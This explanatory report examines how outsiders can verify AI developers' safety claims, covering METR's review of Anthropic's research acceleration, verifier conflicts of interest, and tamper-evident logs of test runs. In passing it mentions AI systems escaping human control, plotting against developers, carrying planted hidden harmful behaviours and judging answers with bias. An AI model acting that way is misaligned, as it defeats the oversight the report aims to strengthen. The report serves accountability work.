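Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was significantly speeding up its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But the company did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of that work.

METR was by then starting a much deeper examination of the same subject. It asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to slow the improvement. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's account of the evidence. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, internal staff surveys and figures for spending on AI agents. It also interviewed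 about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this partly on a combined score from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure as 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and thought that most of it probably came from staff using AI.

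The evidence about the cause was weaker than the evidence about the speed. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR found such reports hard to interpret. In its earlier review of the February report, it had doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. Even if every employee were right, the figure would not show how much faster the company's models were improving.

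METR found no obstacle that seemed likely to slow progress significantly in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information. NDTV reports that members of METR's team also disagreed with each other. Because the estimate concerned well-specified tasks, progress on vaguer or more open-ended work may have been slower.

This acceleration was much like the one METR had described in the spring. People still led the research, and Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting them rather than working on its own. The newer finding shows that ruling out full automation was too narrow a test, but Anthropic may still have been right about Opus 4.6, because it had built more capable models since then.

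METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report, along with other private data. According to ETV Bharat, it concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". This is METR's clearest published disagreement with a developer about a result.

Outsiders could not have reached that conclusion by comparing the two published estimates. In August Anthropic estimated how much faster it was working than it would have without AI. In November METR compared the company's current pace with its pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. Both estimates could have been correct, and they were made about two months apart. METR could judge the August report because it had seen the data behind it.

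### What readers lost to redaction

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. The public version contains the overall estimate and the trend in test scores, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the redactions included the analysis of possible obstacles. Readers can therefore examine part of the argument that Anthropic had sped up, but they must trust METR on much of the reasoning about whether the speedup would continue.

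Redaction does the most damage when the evidence is ambiguous. If a reviewer checks whether a company ran a particular test, readers may need only a yes or no, but METR was trying to combine many uncertain measurements. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to a German translation of its text, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Another competent team might have weighed the same evidence differently, but the redactions prevent other teams from publicly reassessing it.

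Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, had argued in September that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify. An accountant can audit a company's books because there are agreed rules about what they should contain, but Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She also argues that no company's public claims cover all the important questions.

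She concludes that the most urgent task is to produce more evidence, not to verify the claims that companies happen to make. In her view, outside investigators should form hypotheses about the risks, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators to report honestly what they saw, but could judge for themselves what it meant.

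Cotra expects publication to help rival companies copy one another's safety methods, since legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately. It would also let outside scientists help set standards. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have much less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Publication would also expose bad evaluators. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly evaluator and few people will be able to tell.

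Cotra accepts that perfect openness is impossible. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in explained their methods but did not publish their code or the instructions they gave their AI agents. Six weeks after her essay, METR acknowledged that its assessment of Anthropic did not meet the standard she had proposed.

Anthropic defended its redactions partly on safety grounds. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish argued that the redacted evidence would help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He also said that the information was commercially sensitive and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

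Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence about safeguards and incidents, because the public benefits when competitors copy what works. McCandlish's is strongest for evidence about what makes AI research faster, which could increase the danger if competitors used it. Much of the November evidence was about speeding up research, so Anthropic had a better case for redacting it than it would have had for hiding something like the results of a failed safeguard.

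Even so, only one of the two reasons he gave concerns public safety. Details of a more efficient training method might be dangerous to publish, while a chart of staff numbers might only be useful to a competitor. For the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic had labelled each redaction with its reason, and METR had said whether the label was fair. In November, Anthropic described all the redactions together as confidential information that could help other AI developers, which could cover either reason.

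More people could also see the evidence without Anthropic publishing it. thezvi, who wished that Anthropic had redacted less, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read the full report. Lawmakers could then ask their own experts whether METR's interpretation was reasonable. But outside scientists in general would still not have the open debate that Cotra wants.

### What a few invited reviews can establish

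Outside review can lead developers to correct what they report. METR's questions led Anthropic to change what it said about training pressure on Opus 4, and METR's requests led OpenAI to provide fuller records of the Hugging Face incident. Nobody could have made either correction from the published material alone. There are too few cases to show how often developers' claims are accurate, and the available ones are a poor sample.

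The companies all agreed to take part. A developer that expects an embarrassing review can decline it, and outsiders may never learn that anyone asked. Because Anthropic has agreed to so many reviews, it also receives more public criticism than companies that are less open to outsiders. Its long list of known weaknesses is therefore not evidence that its safety work is worse than theirs.

METR's agreement with all three conclusions in the table also does not show that Anthropic was hiding nothing. METR said its methods in the pilot review would not have worked against a company determined to mislead it. As an illustration, if each review had a one-in-five chance of exposing deliberate concealment, and the reviews were independent, all three would miss it about half the time.

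METR carried out all three reviews, so in practice they were not independent of one another. METR says on its website that it has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its experience lets it compare companies and notice when a developer's argument changes. But if METR overlooks a kind of evidence in one review, it may overlook it in every review. In March it repeated Anthropic's mistake about the survey, and it did not discover the mistake until April. A second team with the same access could check for such errors, but no developer has yet published two independent reviews of the same claim.

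## Can a verifier be trusted if the developer selects or pays it?

Anthropic invited METR to review its risk reports, and OpenAI chose the four groups whose work it announced in November. An examiner picked by the company it examines has reasons to be lenient, though that doesn't make it dishonest. Economists have measured how much these incentives distort audits in other industries.

### How a verifier comes to depend on a developer

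A verifier that depends on fees has a reason to avoid harsh reports, because they may lose it the next contract. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder whether its business will dry up. The legal scholar Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, argues that competition between verifiers makes the problem worse, because a developer can shop around for the most lenient one. Strict verifiers then get less work, so the problem can grow without any verifier changing its opinion.

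Even a verifier that takes no fee depends on the developer for access to unreleased models. METR, for example, can study an unreleased Anthropic or OpenAI model only if the company invites it. METR lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download.

METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected how it designed its spring assessment of four developers. For example, it offered them a "silent exit option", apparently so that they could withdraw without publicity. If companies withdrew whenever their findings looked bad, the published report would leave out the bad findings.

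Personal ties matter too. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* People with such careers know where to look for problems, but they may also have friends at the companies they judge. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, hiring honest people would not be enough to keep audits impartial, and the paper's own experiment tested whether better incentives would be.

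### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, although the rules looked strict. An audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably skipping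 some measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a new system, which ran for two years, and left the other 240 under the old one. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
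- Independent engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, on unannounced visits that typically came about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

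| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (tiny particles in the air). Re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have invented numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention.

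The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mostly for extreme violations, so the worst polluters faced the greatest risk from an accurate report.

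Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They have some weaker evidence about accuracy pay, because it started a year after the rest. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped at the plants in the new system but not at the others. They also warn that the results might fade over time, for instance if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors. The results helped convince Gujarat to reform its system in 2015, and software now assigns the auditors at random.

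Who pays can influence even a large, well-known verifier, which might be expected to guard its reputation better than Gujarat's many small audit firms did. In credit rating, a few agencies dominate the market, and the companies that issue bonds usually pay for the ratings. Duflo and her co-authors cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the first agency probably had more business at stake. Concern for its reputation may have restrained that agency somewhat, but did not remove the effect of payment.

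### Which changes could AI audits copy?

Paying from a central pool would be the easiest change to copy. Developers could contribute to a fund that pays verifiers a set fee, whatever they conclude. The fee would have to cover a thorough job, since a verifier that can't afford difficult tests will rely on the developer's own results.

Random assignment is harder, because few groups are qualified and they have different specialities. A lottery might assign a biosecurity group to judge whether a model is plotting against its developer. A verifier also needs time to learn a company's systems and to earn the company's trust with secrets. Duflo and colleagues anticipated a similar problem in financial auditing, where auditors have to learn a client's books, and suggested assigning auditors for longer than a year. An AI scheme could randomly choose one group from a short list of specialists and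 keep it in place for several years.

The other two changes need something that can be measured again. Two competent technicians can measure the pollution level of a plant's waste water in the same way. Some statements about AI can also be rechecked. A second team could recount a survey, check that the released model is the one the developer tested, or rerun a fixed set of questions. Even then, two teams can get different scores without either cheating, as OpenAI and SecureBio did on GPT-6 Astra's virology test.

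A claim that the risk of sabotage is very low does not provide a measurement that a second team could repeat. If a second team reviewed the evidence and disagreed, that would not show which team was wrong. Paying verifiers for agreeing with the second team would be counterproductive, because it would reward them for guessing the conventional answer.

Testing the verifiers may be a way around this. Duflo and her co-authors mention a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012), in which whoever pays for the monitoring randomly changes something and then sees whether the monitor reports it. For AI, this could mean planting a known fault, such as a hidden harmful behavior in a model or a missing run in a set of records, and scoring verifiers on whether they find and report it, which would measure both their skill and their honesty. But the developer would have to help plant the faults without telling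 the verifier, and a verifier who finds planted faults may still miss real ones that look different.

The researchers in Gujarat also had more than 13,000 audit readings, enough to reveal the suspicious cluster just below the limit. AI developers have published only a handful of outside reviews, too few to show a pattern in any one verifier's verdicts, so a lenient verifier could go unnoticed for years.

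### Who pays the AI evaluators?

METR and Apollo Research have opposite policies on payment. METR relies on donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. Its named supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Barnes wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to such donations within limits, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

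METR does accept free use of the companies' models, which it calls significant. A company could withdraw this access after an unwelcome report. METR could probably pay to replace some of it, since it announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it could not buy access to a model that the developer has not released.

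Apollo Research generally charges developers the market rate. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older industries, at least until the field has a better arrangement. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. These rules are sensible, but they don't remove the incentive that mattered in Gujarat, because even if the fee for this year's audit is fixed, the client can still hire someone else next year.

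Transluce is charging no fee for its pilot at OpenAI, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying directly for evaluators from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to CNBC, Anthropic said it was doing this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Individual evaluators can also have financial ties, such as shares in a company they assess. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from work on that developer. Its published norms do not include a cooling-off period, which would make people wait before they evaluate a former employer or take a job at a company they have just evaluated. Such a rule would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but because the field is small, it would also exclude many of the people who understand the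 systems best.

Indirect ties are harder to judge. In September 2026 the blogger Kevin Bass alleged that METR's funding ultimately depends on Anthropic shares donated by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* reports the allegation without verifying it. Moskovitz says the shares belong entirely to his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. The head of Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that Bass says supports METR, wrote that the shares did not go to his organisation. METR's public list of funders names neither Coefficient Giving nor Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, but it also mentions "many others", so it is inconclusive. Even if the allegation were true, the tie would be much weaker than a fee. A donor with Anthropic shares might prefer good news about Anthropic, but Bass's account does not show that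 any donor influenced a review.

The difference in size between verifier and developer may matter more. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, while the leading developers employ thousands. Six of METR's people now work inside a single company. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its new funding. A small verifier depends heavily on a few helpful employees at the developer to explain the developer's systems and find the relevant records.

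### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI publicly defended firing three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, the week before. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni similarly says OpenAI told him that he talked too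 much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company describes a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in an open letter. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns, and says it does not fire employees for raising concerns and will remain very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. OpenAI did not say what the breach was, saying that it generally keeps employment matters private.

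The public evidence can't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and privacy is a normal reason for saying little. But a company that wanted to punish employees for being too frank with investigators could have issued the same statement.

The remaining employees know that two colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lost their jobs and blame their contact with outsiders, but they don't know which conduct the company considered unacceptable. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. An employee in that position might answer a verifier's questions truthfully but stop volunteering information, and the verifier would have no way to tell.

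The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, five weeks later, OpenAI announced new agreements with METR and three other groups, although METR's assessment was narrower than the one it had proposed. The terms for Apollo and Transluce list the employees OpenAI has approved to talk to them. This gives those employees some protection, since the company can hardly object that they spoke at all, but it doesn't protect an unlisted employee who has bad news.

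*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help both sides. They could specify what employees may share and who decides doubtful cases, and require the company to put any alleged breach in writing. A verifier could also make such rules a condition of taking part, and say publicly if a developer refused.

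### Ways to reduce the dependence

Publishing conflicts of interest is the easiest remedy. The research group Epoch AI sets a good example with *Funders*, which lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its donor and date, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. A similar list from METR would do much to settle the argument about Moskovitz. But disclosure does not make a report accurate. Everyone in Gujarat knew that the plants paid their auditors, and the reports were still false. Readers who know about a conflict can't tell how much it has changed the findings.

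Pooled funding does more, because a developer can no longer directly reward a verifier for a favorable report. Contributions would have to be compulsory, or at least committed for several years, so that a developer could not stop paying over a report it disliked. A pool would make the most difference to verifiers that charge fees, such as Apollo and Faculty. It would change little for METR, which depends on developers for access but not for money.

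If a third body assigns the verifier, the developer can no longer shop for one or decide whom to invite. That body needs the power to make the developer give the verifier access. Gujarat had a court order and a regulator that could close plants, but the White House Accord is voluntary and lets each company choose its auditor. Several American proposals would have governments license verification organisations. Weil objects that developers would typically still choose and pay these organisations. Weil would rather use insurers, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

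Using several verifiers would help catch honest mistakes, such as the survey error that METR repeated. It would help less against leniency if the same developer selected all of them. A developer could commission three reviews and publish only the most favorable, unless it had announced all three beforehand. Experts are also scarce, so repeating an existing review leaves fewer of them for companies that nobody has reviewed.

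Government evaluators don't need fees or future contracts from developers, but they can have other reasons to be lenient, especially if their government wants its AI industry to grow. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". Governments may also lack the expertise. Weil points out that if a government could reliably judge the verifiers' technical work, it would have much less need for private verifiers. In Gujarat, the High Court created the private audits to make up for government inspections that it thought had failed.

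In the Gujarat experiment, private firms did the audits under the regulator's authority, and engineering colleges checked their work. A public body could do much the same for AI by assigning specialists from outside government, paying them from a pool, and commissioning re-checks of any results that can be measured again. It would need enough technical staff to recognise a poor re-check, but it would not need to be able to evaluate a model itself.

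## Can a logged record show that no result was altered or left out?

A verifier who depends on the developer for access can miss results that the developer left out, and a few omissions can turn a failed test into a pass. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing any one version of a test. If the developer runs ten independent versions, the chance that the model fails all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so a developer that reports only the best result can show a pass 89% of the time.

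The table shows how little evidence such a pass gives that a model is safe, assuming that half of all models are safe and that a safe model passes any one version 90% of the time.

| Versions run | Chance that a dangerous model passes at least one | Chance that a model with a reported pass is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 82% |
| 3 | 49% | 67% |
| 5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10 | 89% | 53% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

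When a developer has run ten versions of a test, a reported pass barely helps outsiders distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one. If they could see all ten results, they could easily tell the two apart, because a safe model would pass about nine versions and a dangerous one about two.

Real versions of a test are rarely independent. A model that fails one tends to fail the others, so the developer gains less from repeating the test. If all ten versions always agreed, the chance of at least one pass would stay at 20%. Whether or not the versions are independent, outsiders can't interpret the best result unless they know how many runs the developer did.

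### Committing to a result without revealing it

A developer can use a cryptographic commitment to fix a result such as "Run 3: the model refused 171 of 200 dangerous requests" before anyone else sees it. The developer saves the result in a file, computes a short code called a hash from the file and a secret random number, and publishes the hash somewhere that independently records the date. Anyone who later receives the file and the number can recompute the hash and confirm that the developer had recorded that result by that date.

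Without the random number, an outsider who knew the file's format could hash all 201 possible scores and see which one matched. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be "hiding", so that the published code reveals nothing about the file, and "binding", so that nobody can feasibly find a second file that matches the same code.

A developer could still commit to ten different pass marks and later open only the one its model met, so outsiders also need to know how many commitments it has made.

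AI developers already use hashes this way for another purpose. Anthropic publishes a ledger of security flaws that its models have found in other people's software. It can't describe a flaw before the software's maintainers have had time to fix it, so it first publishes only a hash of the details. The ledger held 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. If Anthropic withdraws an entry, it marks the entry as withdrawn and keeps the hash on the list.

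The ledger would need two changes before it could serve as a record of safety tests. Its commitment dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash, so they don't prove when it fixed the details. The ledger also covers only the findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, out of nearly 38,000 candidates. Leaving out the rest is reasonable for software flaws, because many candidates may be false alarms, but a list of the safety results a developer plans to report would omit the results it plans to withhold, which matter most.

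### Blind scoring

Commitments can also show whether a grader changed a score. Developers and researchers often use one AI model to judge another's answers, and the judge may be biased if it is told which model wrote them. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, propose that the judge first score an anonymous answer and publish a hash, computed from the score and a random number, on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. The judge is told which model wrote the answer only after publishing the hash. It then reveals the score, and software on the ledger checks it against the hash.

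A pilot study tested whether naming the model that wrote an answer changes the score the answer receives. Seven models judged answers that three models had given to 58 questions, once without the author's name and once with it. On factual questions, the name made little difference overall. On nine political questions, Llama 3.3 70B gave GPT OSS 120B's answers an average of 1.56 points more when their author was named.

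This is weak evidence of bias, because the samples were small and Pardasani and Singh compared many pairs of judge and author. On factual questions, one of 18 pairs showed a difference significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce. On subjective questions, two of 18 did. They call the work a pilot and say it needs larger samples.

The researchers ran the commitment scheme only on a test ledger and did not measure whether it reduces bias. A judge might still recognise a model by its writing style. Whoever controls the judge could also have it score an answer several times and commit only to the score they liked.

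### Turning commitments into a log

A tamper-evident log keeps commitments in order and lets people count them. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the usual design, a Merkle tree.

A log's operator can hash each entry, join neighbouring hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until one hash remains. The operator then signs and publishes this last hash, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root.

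To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the operator supplies the hash of the third entry, the joint hash of the first two, and the joint hash of the last three. A checker hashes the fourth entry, combines the result with each of these hashes in turn, and should arrive at the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries.

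The operator can also prove that earlier entries have not changed. Suppose an outsider saved the root when the log had four entries. The operator supplies the joint hash of the three newer entries, and the outsider combines it with the old root. The result matches the new root only if the first four entries are still the same.

However, a dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log and show them to different outsiders. Laurie and colleagues say that their specification does not solve this problem, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. For a safety log, several outside groups could save the roots and compare them, so that a developer would have to deceive all of them in the same way.

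### How public logs caught bad certificates

Certificate Transparency has used such logs for more than a decade to check certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates to websites. A certificate is a signed file that links a site to its encryption key, and the browser checks it when someone opens a secure website. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Engineers responded by creating public logs of certificates.

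An authority now submits a new certificate to several logs. Each log returns a signed promise to add the certificate within a set time, usually 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require promises from at least two logs. Anyone can search the logs for certificates that a website's owner never requested.

In 2015 the security company Symantec disclosed that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. According to Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, Google found several more questionable certificates within a few minutes, using only the logs. Symantec investigated again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Symantec may have just searched badly the first time, but Google did not need access to its files to see that the report was incomplete. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued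 from June 2016.

A log is much less useful if nobody reads it. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates without permission for an internet address belonging to Cloudflare, a company that helps run websites. All were in the public logs, and Cloudflare sells a service that monitors those logs. But Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says that the company did not notice them until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025. Its system did not send alerts for that kind of certificate. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the 12 certificates.

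The certificate logs are effective because a false certificate can't fool a browser until someone presents it, and the main browsers reject certificates that are not logged. AI safety tests differ because a bad result is useful to the developer even if nobody else sees it. Customers or regulators could refuse to believe any published score that was not in a log, but this would not force developers to log the scores they chose not to publish.

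Website owners also know which certificates they asked for, while outsiders don't know which tests a developer has run. Outsiders can notice a missing test only if the developer says in advance which tests it will run.

### Registering a plan and logging every run

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers register a plan before they decide whether to deploy a model. The plan would list the kinds of harm they will test for, the failure rate the test should be able to detect, how they will choose samples, and which results would lead to which decisions. It should also name the configurations they will test, since *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a developer can make a model look less dangerous by reporting only results with safeguards switched on.

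Suppose a developer wants to show that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. It plans to run ten versions of a test on the model it expects to release. The model passes a version if it refuses at least 95% of the requests, and the developer will claim that the safeguards work if the model passes at least eight of the ten. A dangerous model with an independent 20% chance of passing each version would meet this standard about once in 13,000 attempts.

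The developer puts a hash of the plan in a public log. Before each run it adds an entry marking its start, and afterwards it adds a hash of the result, even if the run crashed. The public can see each entry's type but not its contents. After ten runs the log has 21 entries: the plan, ten starts and ten results. Outside groups save the log's root hash every day.

The model passes seven versions and fails three, so the developer can't make the claim under its own rule. After release, the developer gives a verifier the files and random numbers behind the 21 entries. The table shows which kinds of cheating the verifier could catch.

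| What the developer does | Caught? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a failed run to a pass after logging it | Yes | The new file does not match the hash |
| Publishes only the seven passes | Yes | The log has ten starts |
| Deletes the failed runs from the log | Yes | The new root is inconsistent with the saved ones |
| Lowers the standard to seven passes | Yes | The plan says eight |
| Tries the test privately before registering the plan | No | The log has no entry for those runs |
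| Logs a false score in the first place | No | A false file has a valid hash too |
| Chooses an easy test | No | An expert has to judge the plan |

Anyone could catch the second kind of cheating by counting the starts, without seeing any scores. Because outsiders would know that ten results exist, the developer could no longer pass for a developer with nothing to report, as it can in Dye's model. It could still refuse to open the three failed runs, but everyone would see that it had refused.

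The entries for starts matter because a developer that logged only finished runs could abandon any run that was going badly and leave no record of it. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which proposes a way to check claims that AI systems have made research discoveries, has a stricter rule. It sets a limit in advance on the overall risk of a false success, and every audit uses up part of that limit once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. If the limit were 5% and the developer planned ten audits, each could have a 0.5% risk. A developer that wanted more attempts would have to plan for them and meet a higher standard in each.

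The most serious gap in a logged record is that the developer can rehearse privately before registering a plan. It could try 30 versions of a test in secret, keep the ten that its model does best on, and register a plan to run those. Every entry in the log would be true, but the result would be misleading. A verifier could make this harder by choosing the versions itself after the developer has registered the plan and committed to a particular model.

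A logged record can still contain false entries. *MemStrata* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI models, published hashes and signatures with its own test results but acknowledged that these do not prevent someone from inventing a run or choosing favourable results outside the recorded system. To catch an invented score, a verifier has to repeat the test or obtain proof that a particular model produced it.

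Recognising a weak test takes human judgement, but registration makes such a test easier to challenge because critics can examine the published plan before the developer has results to defend. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that outside evaluators are most useful for checking whether a test is sensitive and broad enough to support the developer's claim.

### What happened when heart trials were registered

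Evidence from medicine suggests that registration can change reported results. A drug trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can choose the main outcome afterwards, they have several chances to report a success.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart and blood vessel disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers had to declare a trial's main outcome when they registered it on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov.

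| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Registered before publication | 0 of 30 | 25 of 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 | 2 |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

The share of trials that found a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit for some other outcome related to heart disease. If researchers could have chosen their main outcome afterwards, almost half of these trials might have reported a success.

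Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the fall, because many other things may have changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the institute had become more involved in designing and running trials. They did rule out the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with better alternatives, because about 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

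Another reason for caution is that some researchers probably registered their trials after work had begun. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received their first funding by 1996, the year before the law that created the registry. A dated log would show whether a plan was made before the work started.

Registration also does not ensure that results appear. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* reports that only 36% of registered trials from 2007 had posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and no more than about a quarter of those from earlier years. Some of the other trials may have published results in journals, but the registry at least lets outsiders see which trials have not posted results there.

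A drug trial is also much harder to hide than an AI test. A large trial involves hospitals, doctors and thousands of patients, while one employee may be able to test a model in an afternoon. Registration might therefore work less well for AI unless outsiders have another way to find unlogged runs.

### Looking for unlogged runs

Every test uses computing power, which leaves records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies, which rent out computers, report how much computing each customer uses. They would multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the time the chips ran, then support the figure with billing records. The proposal is meant for enforcing export rules, but a verifier could also compare these figures with a developer's log, which would be useful because the developer does not write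 the cloud company's records.

Totals like these are too coarse to reveal most tests. Suppose a cloud company bills a developer for a million chip-hours and the developer can explain all but 1% of them. The unexplained 10,000 chip-hours would be enough for 200 secret tests of 50 chip-hours each. The developer could also use several cloud companies or its own computers.

A more detailed method is to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would hash and timestamp this traffic. The company would keep the original data, and an auditor could later pick hashes at random and send the corresponding data to a secure facility for checking. If the company had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding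 at least one misreported record.

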